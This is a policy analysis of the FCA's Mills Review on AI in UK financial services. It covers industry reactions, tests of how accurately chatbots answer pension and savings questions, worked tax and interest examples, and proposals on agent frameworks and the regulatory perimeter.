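Mills would let the FCA's AI go only as far as the approver stage, where it prepares actions for a supervisor to authorise. That limit is sensible, but it doesn't remove the problem he identifies in firms. He says the Senior Managers Regime gets harder to apply at the approver stage because people find it more challenging to oversee what AI has prepared. An FCA supervisor with fifty AI-drafted requests to approve in a morning could have the same difficulty.

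Firms would have to supply more structured data, more often. Mills says this should reduce one-off requests for information, and he suggests simpler systems or longer transition periods for small firms. He leaves open whether all the data would need to be machine-readable and does not estimate the cost. Those details would largely determine whether the change saved or added work for a small advice firm.

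### The FCA's response on the day

Ashley Alder, the FCA's chair, thanked Mills for a "rich, comprehensive report" and said the report anticipated the fundamental change that agentic AI would bring. He credited the FCA's existing approach, based on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, with helping the regulator keep pace so far. He said the recommendations "build on work the FCA has been doing", including its testing services for firms and its own use of AI.

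Alder did not accept or reject any of the seven. He presented them as a continuation of existing work, which left the Board free to adopt the easier ones without admitting that anything had been missing.

The FCA made a firmer commitment in the notes to its statement, saying it would publish examples of good and poor AI practice later in the year. It described this work as parallel to the review. TheCityUK's members had disagreed about whether the FCA should publish worked examples.

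## Pensions firms respond: Broadstone and Lumera

Actuarial Post's *Comments on FCAs landmark review of AI in financial services* carried two early comments on the review from companies that sell services to pension schemes and providers. David Brooks, head of policy at Broadstone, worried about savers acting on wrong answers. Sami Saadaoui, senior AI architect at Lumera, was hopeful about what providers could do with AI if they sorted out their data. They barely contradict each other, mostly because they have different uses of AI in mind.

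### What Brooks and Saadaoui said

Broadstone is a consultancy that sells actuarial advice, administration and other services to pension schemes and employers. Brooks said pensions are complex and mistakes can have lasting consequences. He accepted that AI can help people engage with and understand their pensions, but said they should treat it as a starting point and that it can't replace professional guidance, information from the scheme or regulated advice.

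He thought one of the FCA's biggest challenges might be protecting people from "bad pension decisions driven by good-looking AI answers". He said generative AI is excellent at sounding authoritative but isn't always right. He wanted as much effort to go into helping the public understand AI's limitations as into the technology itself, and said AI should earn trust through accuracy and accountability.

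Broadstone has some interest in people valuing professional help, though less than a financial adviser would.

Lumera sells administration software and data services to life insurers and pension providers. Saadaoui said AI could raise contributions, help people combine their pension pots and support better-informed decisions at retirement. To achieve this, he said, providers need to unify their data, automate key processes and build flexible technology platforms. Those platforms would have to handle pensions dashboards, new retirement income models and "guided retirement pathways", which steer members towards a way of taking their money.

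That comes close to describing what Lumera sells. The claim could still be right, and a company that works with pension records should know what is wrong with them. But Saadaoui gave no figures for how bad the data is or how much better AI would work if providers fixed it.

Both men want to keep human expertise. Brooks wants the saver to check an AI answer with a person or the scheme before acting on it. Saadaoui wants AI to improve data and cut manual processing while working alongside the provider's staff. He mentions governance and "strong controls" without saying what they would be.

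Lumera had been more specific a month earlier. In Workplace Journal's *Pension reforms will require stronger AI governance, says Lumera* (2026), Saadaoui called governance a bigger challenge than adopting the technology. Actuarial Post's *Governance and controls critical for pension reforms with AI* adds that providers should define where people oversee the system, review its outputs and can intervene. This is much the same as Mills's demand that firms explain what a person "in the loop" does.

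Saadaoui describes much the same benefits as the review. Mills lists four likely uses of AI in pensions: combining pots, nudging people to contribute more, guidance at retirement and recommendations through dashboards. Saadaoui covers the first three and mentions dashboards as something providers' technology must handle. He leaves out the caution in Mills's introduction to the list that AI may increase engagement "while shaping retirement choices". A tool that gets more people to combine their pots increases engagement whether or not combining them is a good idea.

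Brooks's view is closer to what Mills says about consumers in general. Mills warns that people may treat a fluent answer as a reliable one, and that a false claim can keep influencing them after it has been corrected. Citizens Advice had already reported that some clients believed a chatbot over its advisers. This makes Brooks's remedy harder to apply, because a saver who starts with a wrong answer may still partly believe it after the scheme corrects her.

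### How accurate AI tools are on money questions

Brooks offered no evidence that AI tools get pensions wrong, but Which? tested six popular tools in September 2025. It asked them 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights, using a UK internet address and a clean browser each time. Its experts marked 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which includes clear warnings to get professional help.

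In a second test, published in 2026, Which? put 15 common questions about personal finance, including pensions, to the free versions of five tools. Experts again marked the answers on five criteria, which now included honesty. The table shows the scores as percentages.

| Tool | 2025 overall (all topics) | 2026 overall (money only) | 2026 accuracy | 2026 clarity and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
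| Perplexity | 71 | 60 | 58 | 68 |
| Google AI Overviews | 70 | 63 | 61 | 63 |
| Gemini | 69 | 68 | 67 | 70 |
| Copilot | 68 | 66 | 66 | 71 |
| ChatGPT | 64 | 60 | 58 | 66 |
| Meta AI | 55 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

An accuracy score of 58% means the experts gave 58% of the available marks. An answer could lose marks for a small slip, so the score doesn't mean that 42% of the answers were wrong. The ranking is also not very reliable. Perplexity came top in the first test and joint last in the second, which may be due more to the choice of questions than to Perplexity itself.

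Which? named the products but not the model versions behind them. OpenAI's replies mentioned GPT-5 in 2025 and GPT-5.5 in 2026, but that doesn't establish which model produced any particular answer.

The 2026 scores give Brooks some support. Every tool scored higher for clarity than for accuracy, and the gap was widest for the two least accurate tools, Perplexity (ten points) and ChatGPT (eight). Clarity isn't quite the same as sounding authoritative, but a wrong answer is probably harder to catch when it is clear.

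The tools did well when asked how much the state pension is worth, which is easy to look up. But when asked how to trace a lost pension, ChatGPT referred the researchers to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. In the 2025 test, the researchers asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", and neither ChatGPT nor Copilot pointed out that the allowance was £20,000.

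Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI said it got different results when it ran its own tests with search switched on. The small sample is a good reason not to use the scores to rank products or estimate an error rate, but it does less to undermine the finding that ordinary questions can produce serious errors. Josh Wilson, who ran the test, told Rowe in the Which? podcast *Can AI replace financial advice?* that even if only one user in 10 or 20 gets a seriously wrong answer, a lot of people could come to harm.

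Most of the questions Which? asked have the same answer for everybody, but the answer to a pension question often depends on the rules of a particular scheme. Quietroom, a communications consultancy, tested AI tools on questions of this kind. *AI-powered search tools struggle with pension content but most trust answers* (Abdi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Operator agent could not read text inside the expandable sections of a scheme's website. It then gave the wrong answer about when a deferred member, someone who has left the scheme but not yet drawn the pension, could retire. ChatGPT and Google answered some questions using the rules of other schemes. Pensions Expert adds that a tool may not tell the user that it couldn't read the right website.

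Quietroom helps financial firms write more clearly, so it has a reason to blame badly written websites. Its examples are still a problem for Brooks, who wants savers to rely on scheme information instead of AI, because savers may have turned to a chatbot after finding their scheme's website confusing.

Researchers have also compared AI answers with official sources. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) sets out a way to do this with questions drawn from the UK government's website. It splits each answer into separate factual claims, checks them, and records whether the model declined to answer. Recording refusals is relevant to Brooks's complaint, because a model that declines questions it can't answer reliably is much less dangerous than one that guesses.

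The Open Data Institute, a non-profit research body, found that chatbots rarely make that admission. The institute compared official information with answers from models including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. Many answers were correct, but quality varied, particularly on specialised questions. The questions covered public services in general, and the three named models are smaller or older ones.

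The choice of model makes a big difference. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) includes a personal finance test of six closed models, which companies run themselves, and six open ones, which anyone can download. On retirement planning and pension income, the closed models scored 65% to 100% and the open ones 30% to 55%. On income tax planning, the closed models scored 40% to 100% and the open ones 10% to 30%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 performed well most consistently.

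By spring 2026 the best models could answer nearly all of a demanding set of retirement questions, while others failed most of them. This suggests that Brooks's warning about "generative AI" is too broad, although high scores on these questions don't prove that a model knows UK pension rules. A saver using a free app may not know whether it runs on one of the better models.

### What one wrong answer could cost

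Suppose the 60-year-old with a £100,000 pension lives in England, earns £30,000 a year and wants to take the whole pot at once to pay off her mortgage. She asks a chatbot how much tax she will owe. It answers that a quarter of the pot is tax-free and that, as a basic-rate taxpayer, she will owe 20% of the remaining £75,000, or £15,000.

The first two statements are true, but the conclusion is wrong. The £75,000 counts as income in the year she takes it, on top of her salary, so most of it falls in the 40% band at 2026–27 rates. It also takes her income above £100,000, and her personal allowance, the amount she can earn tax-free, falls by £1 for every £2 above that level.

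| | Salary only | Salary and pension |
|---|---|---|
| Income, excluding the tax-free quarter | £30,000 | £105,000 |
| Personal allowance | £12,570 | £10,070 |
| Amount taxed at 20% | £17,430 | £37,700 |
| Amount taxed at 40% | £0 | £57,230 |
| Income tax | £3,486 | £30,432 |

The withdrawal adds £26,946 to her tax bill, which is £11,946 more than the chatbot said.

She could have avoided the extra tax by taking £25,000 in each of four tax years. Only £18,750 a year would have been taxable, and she would have stayed in the 20% band. Her total tax on the pension would have been £15,000, assuming her salary and the tax thresholds stayed the same and ignoring investment growth. The chatbot's figure is correct for that plan, but she asked about a different one.

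She might not find out in time, either. Providers often apply an emergency tax code to a first withdrawal, which taxes it as if the saver will receive the same sum every month. Her provider could deduct about £32,000, and she would have to reclaim the difference. She also couldn't simply put the money back, because taking it this way cuts the amount she can pay into such pensions with tax relief to £10,000 a year.

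This example is hypothetical, and a strong model would probably get it right, but it shows why Brooks's remedy, better public understanding, may not be enough. Mills divides the public into four groups by their confidence with AI and their awareness of its limits. The two groups that already doubt AI's ability to admit ignorance and avoid misleading people make up 74% of adults. A campaign warning them that chatbots make mistakes would mostly repeat what they already think.

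Even if the saver knows that chatbots make mistakes, she would have to check the £15,000 figure to find out that it is wrong. The evidence on whether people check is mixed. Quietroom reported that around 70% of users accept AI search summaries at face value, whereas most people in Yonder's survey who had used AI to shop for a financial product compared its answer with something else. People may well be more careful when they are about to buy something. A prompt to book a free Pension Wise appointment before withdrawing the money would probably serve Brooks's purposes better than a general warning.

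### Pensions data and the dashboards

Saadaoui's argument is about a different failure, in which the AI tool reasons correctly from bad records. Pensions dashboards are a good test of this argument. These online services are meant to show people all their pensions, including the State Pension, in one place. Regulations made in 2023 gave schemes and providers until 31 October 2026 to connect to the system behind the dashboards.

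A pensions dashboard relies on each scheme's own records rather than a central copy. Once the user proves who she is, the system sends details such as her name, date of birth and National Insurance number to the connected schemes, and each one searches its records for a match. If a former employer's scheme has her under a previous surname or has the wrong National Insurance number, it may not find her.

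If an AI tool used the dashboard to suggest how she could combine her pots, it couldn't include a pension that the dashboard had missed, so its plan would start from the wrong total. Even if the dashboard showed every pot, the tool might recommend giving up a valuable guarantee if it compared only charges and pot sizes. Some older pensions guarantee the rate at which savers can turn the pot into an income, and people who transfer out can lose that rate.

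This supports Saadaoui's claim that good data has to come before much of what he hopes for. The review also supports it, though less directly. Mills cites the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which called data quality "the single most significant barrier" to scaling AI in financial services. That finding covers finance as a whole, so it doesn't show how pensions compare. Mills also notes that providers describe their products in different terms and formats, and that there is no universal machine-readable catalogue.

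But Mills says AI can work with untidy material such as letters and scanned documents, so providers may not need to clean all their data before they start. A chatbot that explains a benefit statement needs less from the provider's database than a system that recommends a transfer. Mills suggests matching the quality of the data to the decision, which would let a provider begin with low-risk uses while it repairs its records. Saadaoui's comment could leave a provider thinking it has to replace its whole platform before using AI.

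Better records would also do little to prevent the errors that worry Brooks. The chatbot got the saver's tax question wrong because it ignored how income tax bands work, and it could have made the same mistake even if her provider's data had been perfect. Quietroom's cases are closer to Saadaoui's concern, but those errors were partly caused by website text, which a provider can rewrite without buying a new administration system.

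### What neither man addressed

Neither Brooks nor Saadaoui said whether the companies behind general-purpose AI tools should need FCA authorisation when their products answer pension questions. Brooks came closer, asking for accountability and calling the danger a challenge for the FCA, but much of that danger comes from tools the FCA doesn't regulate. Saadaoui said regulation should evolve alongside innovation, but he was talking about helping firms adopt AI responsibly and didn't name a rule he would change.

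Others in pensions were more specific. In its submission to the Mills Review, Quietroom asked the FCA to set minimum standards for firms' content, require transparency from AI providers and clarify the boundary between information, guidance and advice.

The two comments also don't address who should pay for a mistake. A saver who loses £11,946 after following a general-purpose chatbot has no formal route to compensation. If her provider's own AI tool had given the same answer, she could at least complain to the provider.

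Abdi reported that the Consumer Duty applies to AI-driven interactions and that schemes remain accountable when members act on incorrect information. This claim is too broad, because the Pensions Regulator oversees occupational schemes and the Duty does not apply to them. It is also hard to see how any scheme or provider could be accountable for everything ChatGPT tells its members.

Neither Brooks nor Saadaoui mentioned Mills's proposal for a free public AI service, which could cover pensions guidance and might be run by the body behind MoneyHelper. The service would be an obvious way to provide the safe "starting point" that Brooks wants. It would also need the reliable pensions information that Saadaoui wants, and someone would have to decide who was responsible for its wrong answers.

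## Wealth managers and banks respond: can AI close the advice gap?

Wealth managers and savings firms mostly welcomed the review. Investment Week's *FCA’s AI review welcomed as opportunity to close 'advice gap'* (2026) reported on 6 July that leaders in wealth and advice particularly liked its sections on cutting the cost of advice and offering other kinds of guidance. Mills had given them grounds for optimism by reporting that only 9% of consumers use traditional advice and that £300bn sits in low-interest accounts. These are separate problems, because a saver can move to a better account without advice, and AI could help a lot with one and very little with the other.

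### What Fidelity, Moneybox and Quilter said

Marianna Hunt, a personal finance specialist at the investment company Fidelity International, said AI tools are changing how people research and plan, particularly younger investors. She worried that the quality of online information varies widely. In her full comment in IFA Magazine's *Industry reacts as FCA publishes Mills Review into impact of AI*, she argued for letting financial institutions do more, such as offering targeted support. Firms can offer targeted support without AI, so Hunt was mostly using a report about AI to argue for a change that doesn't depend on it. Fidelity sells investments to the public and would benefit from more freedom to suggest them.

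Brian Byrnes of Moneybox, a saving and investing app, was keener on the technology. He thought AI could make guidance and advice cheaper and easier to get, and that AI that influences financial decisions should meet the same standards as regulated firms. He saw the most promise in combining AI with the expertise and accountability of regulated firms. Moneybox has a commercial interest in this view, since it would want to sell roughly that combination.

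Quilter, a wealth manager that oversees £160.5bn for its customers, surveyed 2,002 UK adults in April and May with the research company Boring Money. In Quilter's *Mills Review underlines importance of AI accountability and oversight* (2026), proposition director Sam Christopher said 42% of savers and investors would be comfortable with AI explaining financial concepts, but only 24% with AI recommending investments. Nearly half said they would trust AI more if a regulated provider guaranteed that its information was accurate, which Christopher saw as an opportunity for financial firms.

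Quilter sells advice and has its own investment app, so the result suits its business. People were also responding to the idea of guaranteed accuracy, which no provider can honestly promise from a language model. A provider could instead promise to compensate customers for the model's mistakes, but Quilter's figures don't show how many people that would persuade.

Christopher also reported that nearly nine in ten under-45s are comfortable using AI to support financial decisions, and he expected adoption to grow as they build wealth. He may be right, but "support" could mean anything from explaining a pension charge to picking a portfolio.

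Portfolio Adviser's *'An essential guiding light for firms'* reported that some experts had warned that "alignment between regulators and firms was crucial", but nobody it quoted used the word "alignment". Christopher came closest, saying firms and regulators should work together so that innovation can flourish while consumers stay protected. Byrnes wanted consumer protections to develop as fast as AI does, and said the work "cannot wait". Neither identified anything on which the FCA and firms were misaligned, which makes the warning hard to act on.

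### More clients for each adviser

AI could narrow the advice gap by helping advisers serve more people, or by serving people who have no adviser. Advice businesses prefer that AI help advisers. Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, which represents wealth managers and advisers, told Panayi (2026), in *AI review to 'make retirement planning more accessible'*, that the opportunity was to improve services with AI rather than replace people. Tuahene (2026), in *AI can answer the advice gap*, reported a similar message for mortgage advisers, that they need not fear the findings but should rethink how they work.

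Mills expects something similar. Professional Adviser's *FCA review predicts AI will reshape investment management through ‘agentic finance’* (2026) highlighted his example of advisers who use AI to compare products and then sign off the recommendation themselves. Ben Goss, chief executive of Dynamic Planner, which sells planning software to advisers, said agentic AI could give advice firms the capacity to "serve more clients more profitably". According to Dynamic Planner's own research, one in ten firms already serves clients with agentic AI or chatbots.

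But extra capacity alone would not close the gap. The FCA equates a fifth of UK adults with 11 million people, which implies about 55 million adults, so the 9% who get advice number about 5 million. If AI let every adviser take on twice as many clients, another 5 million people would get advice. The FCA estimates that the market underserves 23 million, so even if every new client came from that group, 18 million would still be without help.

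Advisers who save time with AI might not use it to serve people with small savings. An adviser who charges 1% a year earns £5,000 from a client with £500,000 and £200 from a client with £20,000. If AI saves her a day a week, she has a good reason to spend it looking for more clients like the first one. The ABI, the insurers' trade body, told the FCA in response to its plans for simpler advice that these services needed to be commercially viable if they were to reach many more people.

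### Who uses AI without an adviser

Some people without an adviser already use AI to help with their finances. Mills reports that 92% of consumers do at least one personal finance task and that 16% of those use AI to help, or about 15% of all consumers. Even if everyone who takes regulated advice were among the AI users, around 6% of adults, or some 3 million people, would still be using AI without an adviser. This is a rough minimum because the figure for people taking regulated advice comes from an older survey.

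About six in ten AI users in Yonder's survey want more than explanations and ask AI to suggest what they should do. That is roughly one adult in ten, about as many as take regulated advice.

A survey of habits and attitudes can't show whether the suggestions leave them better off. Citizens Advice, which sees more and more people using and trusting chatbots for financial advice, told Mills that the advice lacked nuance. Some younger investors may still be relying on it heavily. Katten's *Charlotte Hill discusses FCA findings on young investors* reports that 38% of the 666 investors aged 18 to 40 surveyed by the FCA thought it acceptable to invest based solely on an AI tool's output. Nearly a third wrongly assumed that the Ombudsman or the FSCS would cover them if the advice went wrong.

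The people AI reaches first may not be those who most need help. Mills says people who use AI for their finances tend to be younger, in work and on higher incomes. Those who see no benefit in it, or say nothing would encourage them to use it, are generally older and on lower incomes. Fidelity's research is also limited as evidence about the advice gap, because it covers people who already invest. It found that almost 22% of UK retail investors had used generative AI to inform investment decisions, but Mills cites a survey in which only 35% of adults held any investments.

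### Greg Davies's objection

In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, Greg Davies, head of behavioural finance at Oxford Risk, said that giving everyone a "plausible-sounding chatbot" would not close the advice gap, because AI only improves outcomes if it is built around a real understanding of the client. He said that as AI starts to act as well as recommend, firms should have "auditable suitability logic", "behavioural insight" and strict limits on their AI, as well as efficiency.

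The saver with £20,000 in a 1% account shows why these might matter, though Davies didn't spell them out. She has said she may need half the money at short notice. A chatbot could fail to account for this and recommend locking up all £20,000 for two years at the best rate on the market, and it might do so with a fluent explanation and every fact about the account correct.

With auditable suitability logic, the firm would have a record of what the saver said, which accounts that ruled out and why it chose the one it did. If she complained, someone could find the step that went wrong. A chatbot's explanation is a poor substitute, because a language model can give a convincing reason for a recommendation it reached in some other way.

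Behavioural insight is about what she will do after taking the advice. Suppose she tells the firm she is comfortable with risk and puts the £20,000 into shares. The market falls by 20%, and she panics, sells for £16,000 and misses the recovery. The recommendation may have suited her answers, but it was wrong for someone who sells when the market falls. Limits would be the simplest of the three to build. The firm could bar its AI from moving more than a set amount, or from putting money anywhere she couldn't withdraw it.

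Oxford Risk sells behavioural finance tools to wealth managers and advisers, so Davies was describing a need his company meets. But Mills makes much the same point in an annex. He says an AI agent needs accurate "goal data" about what the customer wants, and will otherwise "pursue the wrong objective competently".

Davies disagrees with the FCA about how well firms need to understand a customer. Targeted support deliberately works without a full picture of the individual, and the new rules on simpler advice do not require advisers to carry out elaborate tests of a customer's attitude to risk. If every service had to meet Davies's standard, services would probably cost more and reach fewer people.

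His objection is strongest for investments and pensions, where a wrong answer can be expensive and hard to reverse. It is much weaker for a saver who wants to move from one easy-access account to another that pays more and has the same FSCS protection, because the firm doesn't need to know much about her psychology.

Goss wanted something close to Davies's audit trail. He said AI should use explainable, repeatable algorithms, so that the same inputs always lead to the same outputs. Language models don't usually work like that, and can give different answers when someone rephrases a question or asks it twice. A firm could get round this by using a language model to talk to the customer and conventional software to work out the recommendation. Goss would presumably favour that arrangement, since Dynamic Planner sells planning software.

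### What £300bn could earn

The case for AI is easier to make with savings. If the £300bn in low-interest accounts earned one more percentage point, savers would receive an extra £3bn a year:

£300bn × 0.01 = £3bn

Averaged over 55 million adults, that is about £55 each. The saver with £20,000 would get £200.

Savers would gain the full £3bn only if everyone with money in these accounts moved it or persuaded their bank to pay more. Comparison sites have listed better rates for years, and the money is still there. AI would have to get people to act as well as inform them, and so far people seem to use it less for savings than for harder decisions. Mills reports that 12% of people who manage savings use AI to help, compared with 20% of those who review investments.

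The next table shows what would happen if only some people moved. It assumes each group holds an average share of the £300bn. This probably overstates AI's effect, because its keenest users tend to be younger and have had less time to save.

| Who moves their money | Amount moved | Extra interest a year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | £300bn | £3bn |
| The 20% who would use autonomous AI | £60bn | £600m |
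| The 12% who already use AI when managing savings | £36bn | £360m |
| The 4% who would "definitely" use autonomous AI | £12bn | £120m |

Savers would also have to keep what they gained. If an AI tool cost £10 a month, the saver with £20,000 would pay £120 a year to earn her extra £200, and someone with less than £12,000 would pay more than they gained. A free tool might earn commission from banks instead, which would give its provider a reason to show her the account that pays the most commission, even if another paid more interest.

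Banks can afford high rates for savers who shop around partly because so many others don't. For example, a bank that pays 1% on £10bn of savings and 4% on another £2bn has an annual interest bill of £180m (£100m plus £80m). If AI agents moved everybody to the 4% account, the bill would rise to £480m. The bank could keep it at £180m by paying everyone 1.5%, but that would shift £50m a year from active savers to inactive ones.

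In practice, competition would stop many banks from doing exactly that, and savers as a whole would probably gain something. But the example shows why multiplication alone isn't enough to get from £300bn to £3bn. Mills says the benefits of AI will reach consumers only where firms remain accountable and markets are "competitive enough to pass them on".

### The banks' suppliers speak for them

Banks hold many of these deposits and stand to lose cheap funding if AI prompts savers to move their money. Retail Banker International gathered reactions from eight organisations, none of them a bank. Most sell technology or advice to banks and tended to present the change as a reason to modernise. SaaScada, which sells core banking software, compared running AI on old systems to racing an Aston Martin over cobblestones.

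San Nakra-Shah of ChilliMint Europe thought banks would soon be "competing to become the option an AI recommends". The consultancy Baringa went further in its paper *The Mills Review*, arguing that a bank missing from the AI's answer is no longer in the market for that decision. If they are right, who gains will depend on how banks compete for a place in the answer. Savers would gain if banks raised rates, but if banks paid for placement, much of the money would go to whoever runs the AI tool.

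Nakra-Shah expected people to get used to AI as they did to contactless cards, which she had worked on at Barclays. The comparison is only partly convincing. Someone who taps a card knows within seconds whether it worked, and a mistake costs a few pounds, but someone who lets an AI agent choose her investments may not know for ten years whether it chose well. Charlotte Byrne of the consultancy Capco was more careful about the same survey, and said firms should distinguish curiosity from trust.

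James Towner of ArvatoConnect, which provides customer services for other organisations, was the most critical. He said his company's research found that more than three-quarters of finance leaders thought their AI strategy could exclude vulnerable customers, but only a quarter were both testing systems against realistic cases and building clear ways for customers to reach a person. He wanted the FCA to explain how firms can show good outcomes when AI makes more decisions. Otherwise, he said, telling firms to follow the Consumer Duty could set them "an impossible task". ArvatoConnect has a commercial interest in human support, but many respondents to the Mills Review had raised the same difficulty.

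### A framework for AI agents

Before an AI agent can move the saver's money, her bank needs to know whose agent it is and what she has allowed it to do. Mills's fifth recommendation is that the FCA consider leading work on a framework for this. The saver would give the agent a mandate that the bank could verify. The mandate might cover only savings accounts, forbid the agent to lock up her money and let her cancel at any time. The framework would also set out what records firms must keep and who is responsible when an agent goes wrong.

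Mills gives the FCA four options:

1. Create a trusted agent protocol that firms would follow when they build AI agents.
2. Develop standards for agents through Open Finance, which would extend the secure sharing of bank account data to savings, investments, pensions and insurance.
3. Agree principles with regulators and standard-setters in other countries.
4. Build a protocol with other UK regulators, possibly for the whole economy.

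Mills recommends the Open Finance route, partly because the FCA already has a roadmap for it. An industry committee could write the standards with input from regulators, and firms in different markets would then use the same ones. The main drawback is that agents could be handling people's savings and insurance before the standards are ready. Mills seems to recognise this, because he adds that a separate protocol is also viable and that the FCA could pursue both.

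International principles would help agents work across borders, and Mills says the FCA could combine them with domestic work. A protocol for the whole economy would let one agent switch the saver's energy supplier as well as her bank account. Mills thinks the benefits of such a protocol could be vast but accepts that it may be beyond the FCA's powers or capacity. Even the Open Finance option depends on others, because an agent has to be linked to a real customer and digital identity is outside the FCA's remit.

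Payment firms had the most to say about these problems. Emma Banymandhub, chief executive of The Payments Association, said that 58% of UK online merchants in its research believed AI agents had already made purchases on their sites. Only 41% were confident in the rules on who is liable for a mistake.

OpenPayd, a payments infrastructure provider, called the review an important step. It wanted Mills to recognise that companies like it build many of the controls on identity, authorisation and fraud. Mills includes identity and payments among the six things agentic finance needs, though OpenPayd presumably wanted a bigger role in designing them.

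Bharat Mistry of the security company TrendAI thought the review underestimated synthetic identity fraud, in which criminals combine real and invented details to create a fictitious person. Mills does mention synthetic identities, but Mistry's concern is serious for this framework because a bank could check an agent's mandate perfectly and still be dealing with a customer who doesn't exist.

Nobody in this group rejected the idea of a framework. Fidelity, Moneybox and Quilter didn't discuss it, even though Christopher expected people to use agents far more.

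### A free public service

Mills's last recommendation is meant to help people whom firms may not want to serve. He suggests that the FCA bring together government, firms, consumer groups and the debt advice sector to explore a free AI service for financial information and guidance. He worries that the best AI tools will cost money or come with commercial interests attached. 11% of AI users already pay for a tool for their own use.

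The service could help people understand their pension choices, find debt advice, spot scams or make a complaint. It might connect existing services through one interface, or the partners could pay an outside company to build it. Mills also allows for industry to run it under public-interest governance. The Money and Pensions Service, the public body behind MoneyHelper, could have a central role in running it. Because Mills has information and guidance in mind, the service would probably explain the options without recommending one, so some people would still need advice.

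None of the firms or trade bodies quoted by IFA Magazine, Portfolio Adviser, International Adviser and Retail Banker International mentioned this proposal. Their comments were short, and leaving it out doesn't mean they oppose it. But the omission is odd, given how keen the industry is to talk about the advice gap. Firms might have to help pay for the service, and some of its users might otherwise have gone to them for targeted support. Mills anticipated some reluctance, noting that the partners' incentives "may not be fully aligned".

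TheCityUK's members had told Mills in March that always-on, low-cost support from AI could substantially narrow the gap. That is plausible because the support would cost providers little, but some customers would still be unprofitable. A wealth manager charging 1% a year would earn £30 from a customer with £3,000, and one long phone call could cost that much. A public service could help that customer without needing to make a profit, though Mills leaves the partners to work out who would fund it.

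## Should general-purpose AI tools be regulated? Trade bodies and lawyers respond

Savers already ask chatbots questions that a business would normally need FCA authorisation to answer. Mills's first recommendation is about how the FCA should respond. Trade bodies and lawyers said more about it than pensions firms did, and mostly welcomed it, but they disagreed about how much Mills had proposed.

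### What Mills recommended

Mills recommends that the FCA "consider" reviewing the general-purpose AI tools outside the regulatory perimeter. That review would examine how people use them for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and how that affects consumers, competition and growth. It would also look for regulatory arbitrage, where a company offers much the same service as a regulated firm while staying outside the rules.

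He wants lawyers to work on the review alongside policy and competition experts, because it is unclear how several legal tests apply to a chatbot. For example, a single conversation can include both guidance and advice, and it is uncertain whether a tool that answers questions on any subject is giving financial advice "by way of business". The rules on promoting and arranging financial products raise similar problems if one tool explains a product, compares it with others and helps the user buy it.

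The FCA would then decide whether to change its guidance, recommend that the government move the perimeter, or keep its current approach. Mills doesn't say which he would choose, but he says guidance could provide clarity without new legislation.

He is inconsistent about the timetable. He says at one point that the FCA should consider conducting the review within three to six months, but elsewhere he recommends finishing it in that time. Under the stricter version, the FCA had until 6 January 2027 to finish.

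Mills also wants the FCA to monitor how far people rely on AI, to talk to the companies that provide it and to prepare ways to intervene. He says evidence of consumer harm, market distortion or arbitrage should trigger any intervention, but he doesn't suggest how much evidence would be enough.

### The powers the FCA might ask for

In the longer term, Mills suggests that the FCA consider asking the government for more power under three sets of rules.

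The **Designated Activities Regime** lets the Treasury apply FCA rules to a specific activity. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) notes that this works even if the provider is not otherwise regulated. The Treasury could, for example, designate personal pension suggestions made through a general-purpose AI tool. The FCA could then require the tool to display a clear warning and refer users to Pension Wise, without requiring its provider to be fully authorised.

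Mills wants the FCA to have direct powers under this regime but doesn't describe them. If he means that the FCA could choose which activities to regulate, that would be a big change, because government and Parliament currently make that decision.

Mills wants the FCA to be able to use the Critical Third Parties regime for more than systemic problems. But the regime covers only the services that suppliers provide to the financial sector. Even if the Treasury designated OpenAI, regulators would oversee only what it sells to banks and insurers, and a saver who used ChatGPT at home to ask about her pension would be no better protected.

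The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act lets the Competition and Markets Authority regulate the most powerful technology companies and act against businesses that break consumer law. Mills would give the FCA and other sector regulators direct powers under the Act, but does not specify which powers. The consumer powers would be more useful against a chatbot that misled people about pensions, and the digital markets powers against a dominant AI assistant that hid rival products.

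The FCA could not give itself any of these powers, and it does not seem eager to ask for them. In October, Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reported that Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, had ruled out calling for legislative change.

### What the headlines said

Readers of the news on 6 July could have thought the FCA was much closer to regulating general-purpose AI tools than it was. The News International's *UK regulator may bring ChatGPT, Claude under its rules* (2026) was defensible, since "may" is a weak claim. Koopman (2026), in *FCA eyes tougher AI rules as Brits turn to chatbots*, attributed to the FCA what was so far only Mills's advice. Stanciuc (2026), in *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*, attributed the idea to Mills and described the proposed review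 accurately in her opening lines.

The phrase "regulating AI models directly" is misleading. Moving the perimeter would require a company to get authorisation to give a certain kind of help, but the FCA would not be approving the model itself.

Mills is partly to blame for the confusion because he called the recommendation "Secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter". That sounds like a decision to change the perimeter, but he proposes a review that could end with no change.

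Some professionals also overstated what the FCA had committed to do. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) told clients that the FCA "will review the regulatory perimeter within three to six months". The Investment Association referred to the FCA's "commitment" to secure the perimeter. The FCA had made no such commitment by then, and its Board had only noted a draft of the review.

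### One pensions question, three services

The 60-year-old with a £100,000 pension also has an old one worth £20,000, from a job she left in the 1990s. The old pension charges 1% a year and the new one 0.5%. But the old one guarantees her a yearly income for life of 9% of the pot, and the best rate she could get elsewhere is 6%. She wants to know whether to combine the two pensions, but she has forgotten about the guarantee.

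Combining them would save her £100 a year in charges. But if she later used the £20,000 to buy an income, she would get £1,200 a year for life instead of £1,800.

A regulated adviser has to make a suitable recommendation, which means finding out what each pension offers. The adviser should discover the guarantee and would probably tell her to keep the old pension. If the adviser missed it, she could complain that the advice was unsuitable, and the Ombudsman could order the firm to compensate her. If the firm had failed, she might be able to claim from the FSCS. But a fee of £1,000 to £3,000 would use up roughly two to five years of the extra income.

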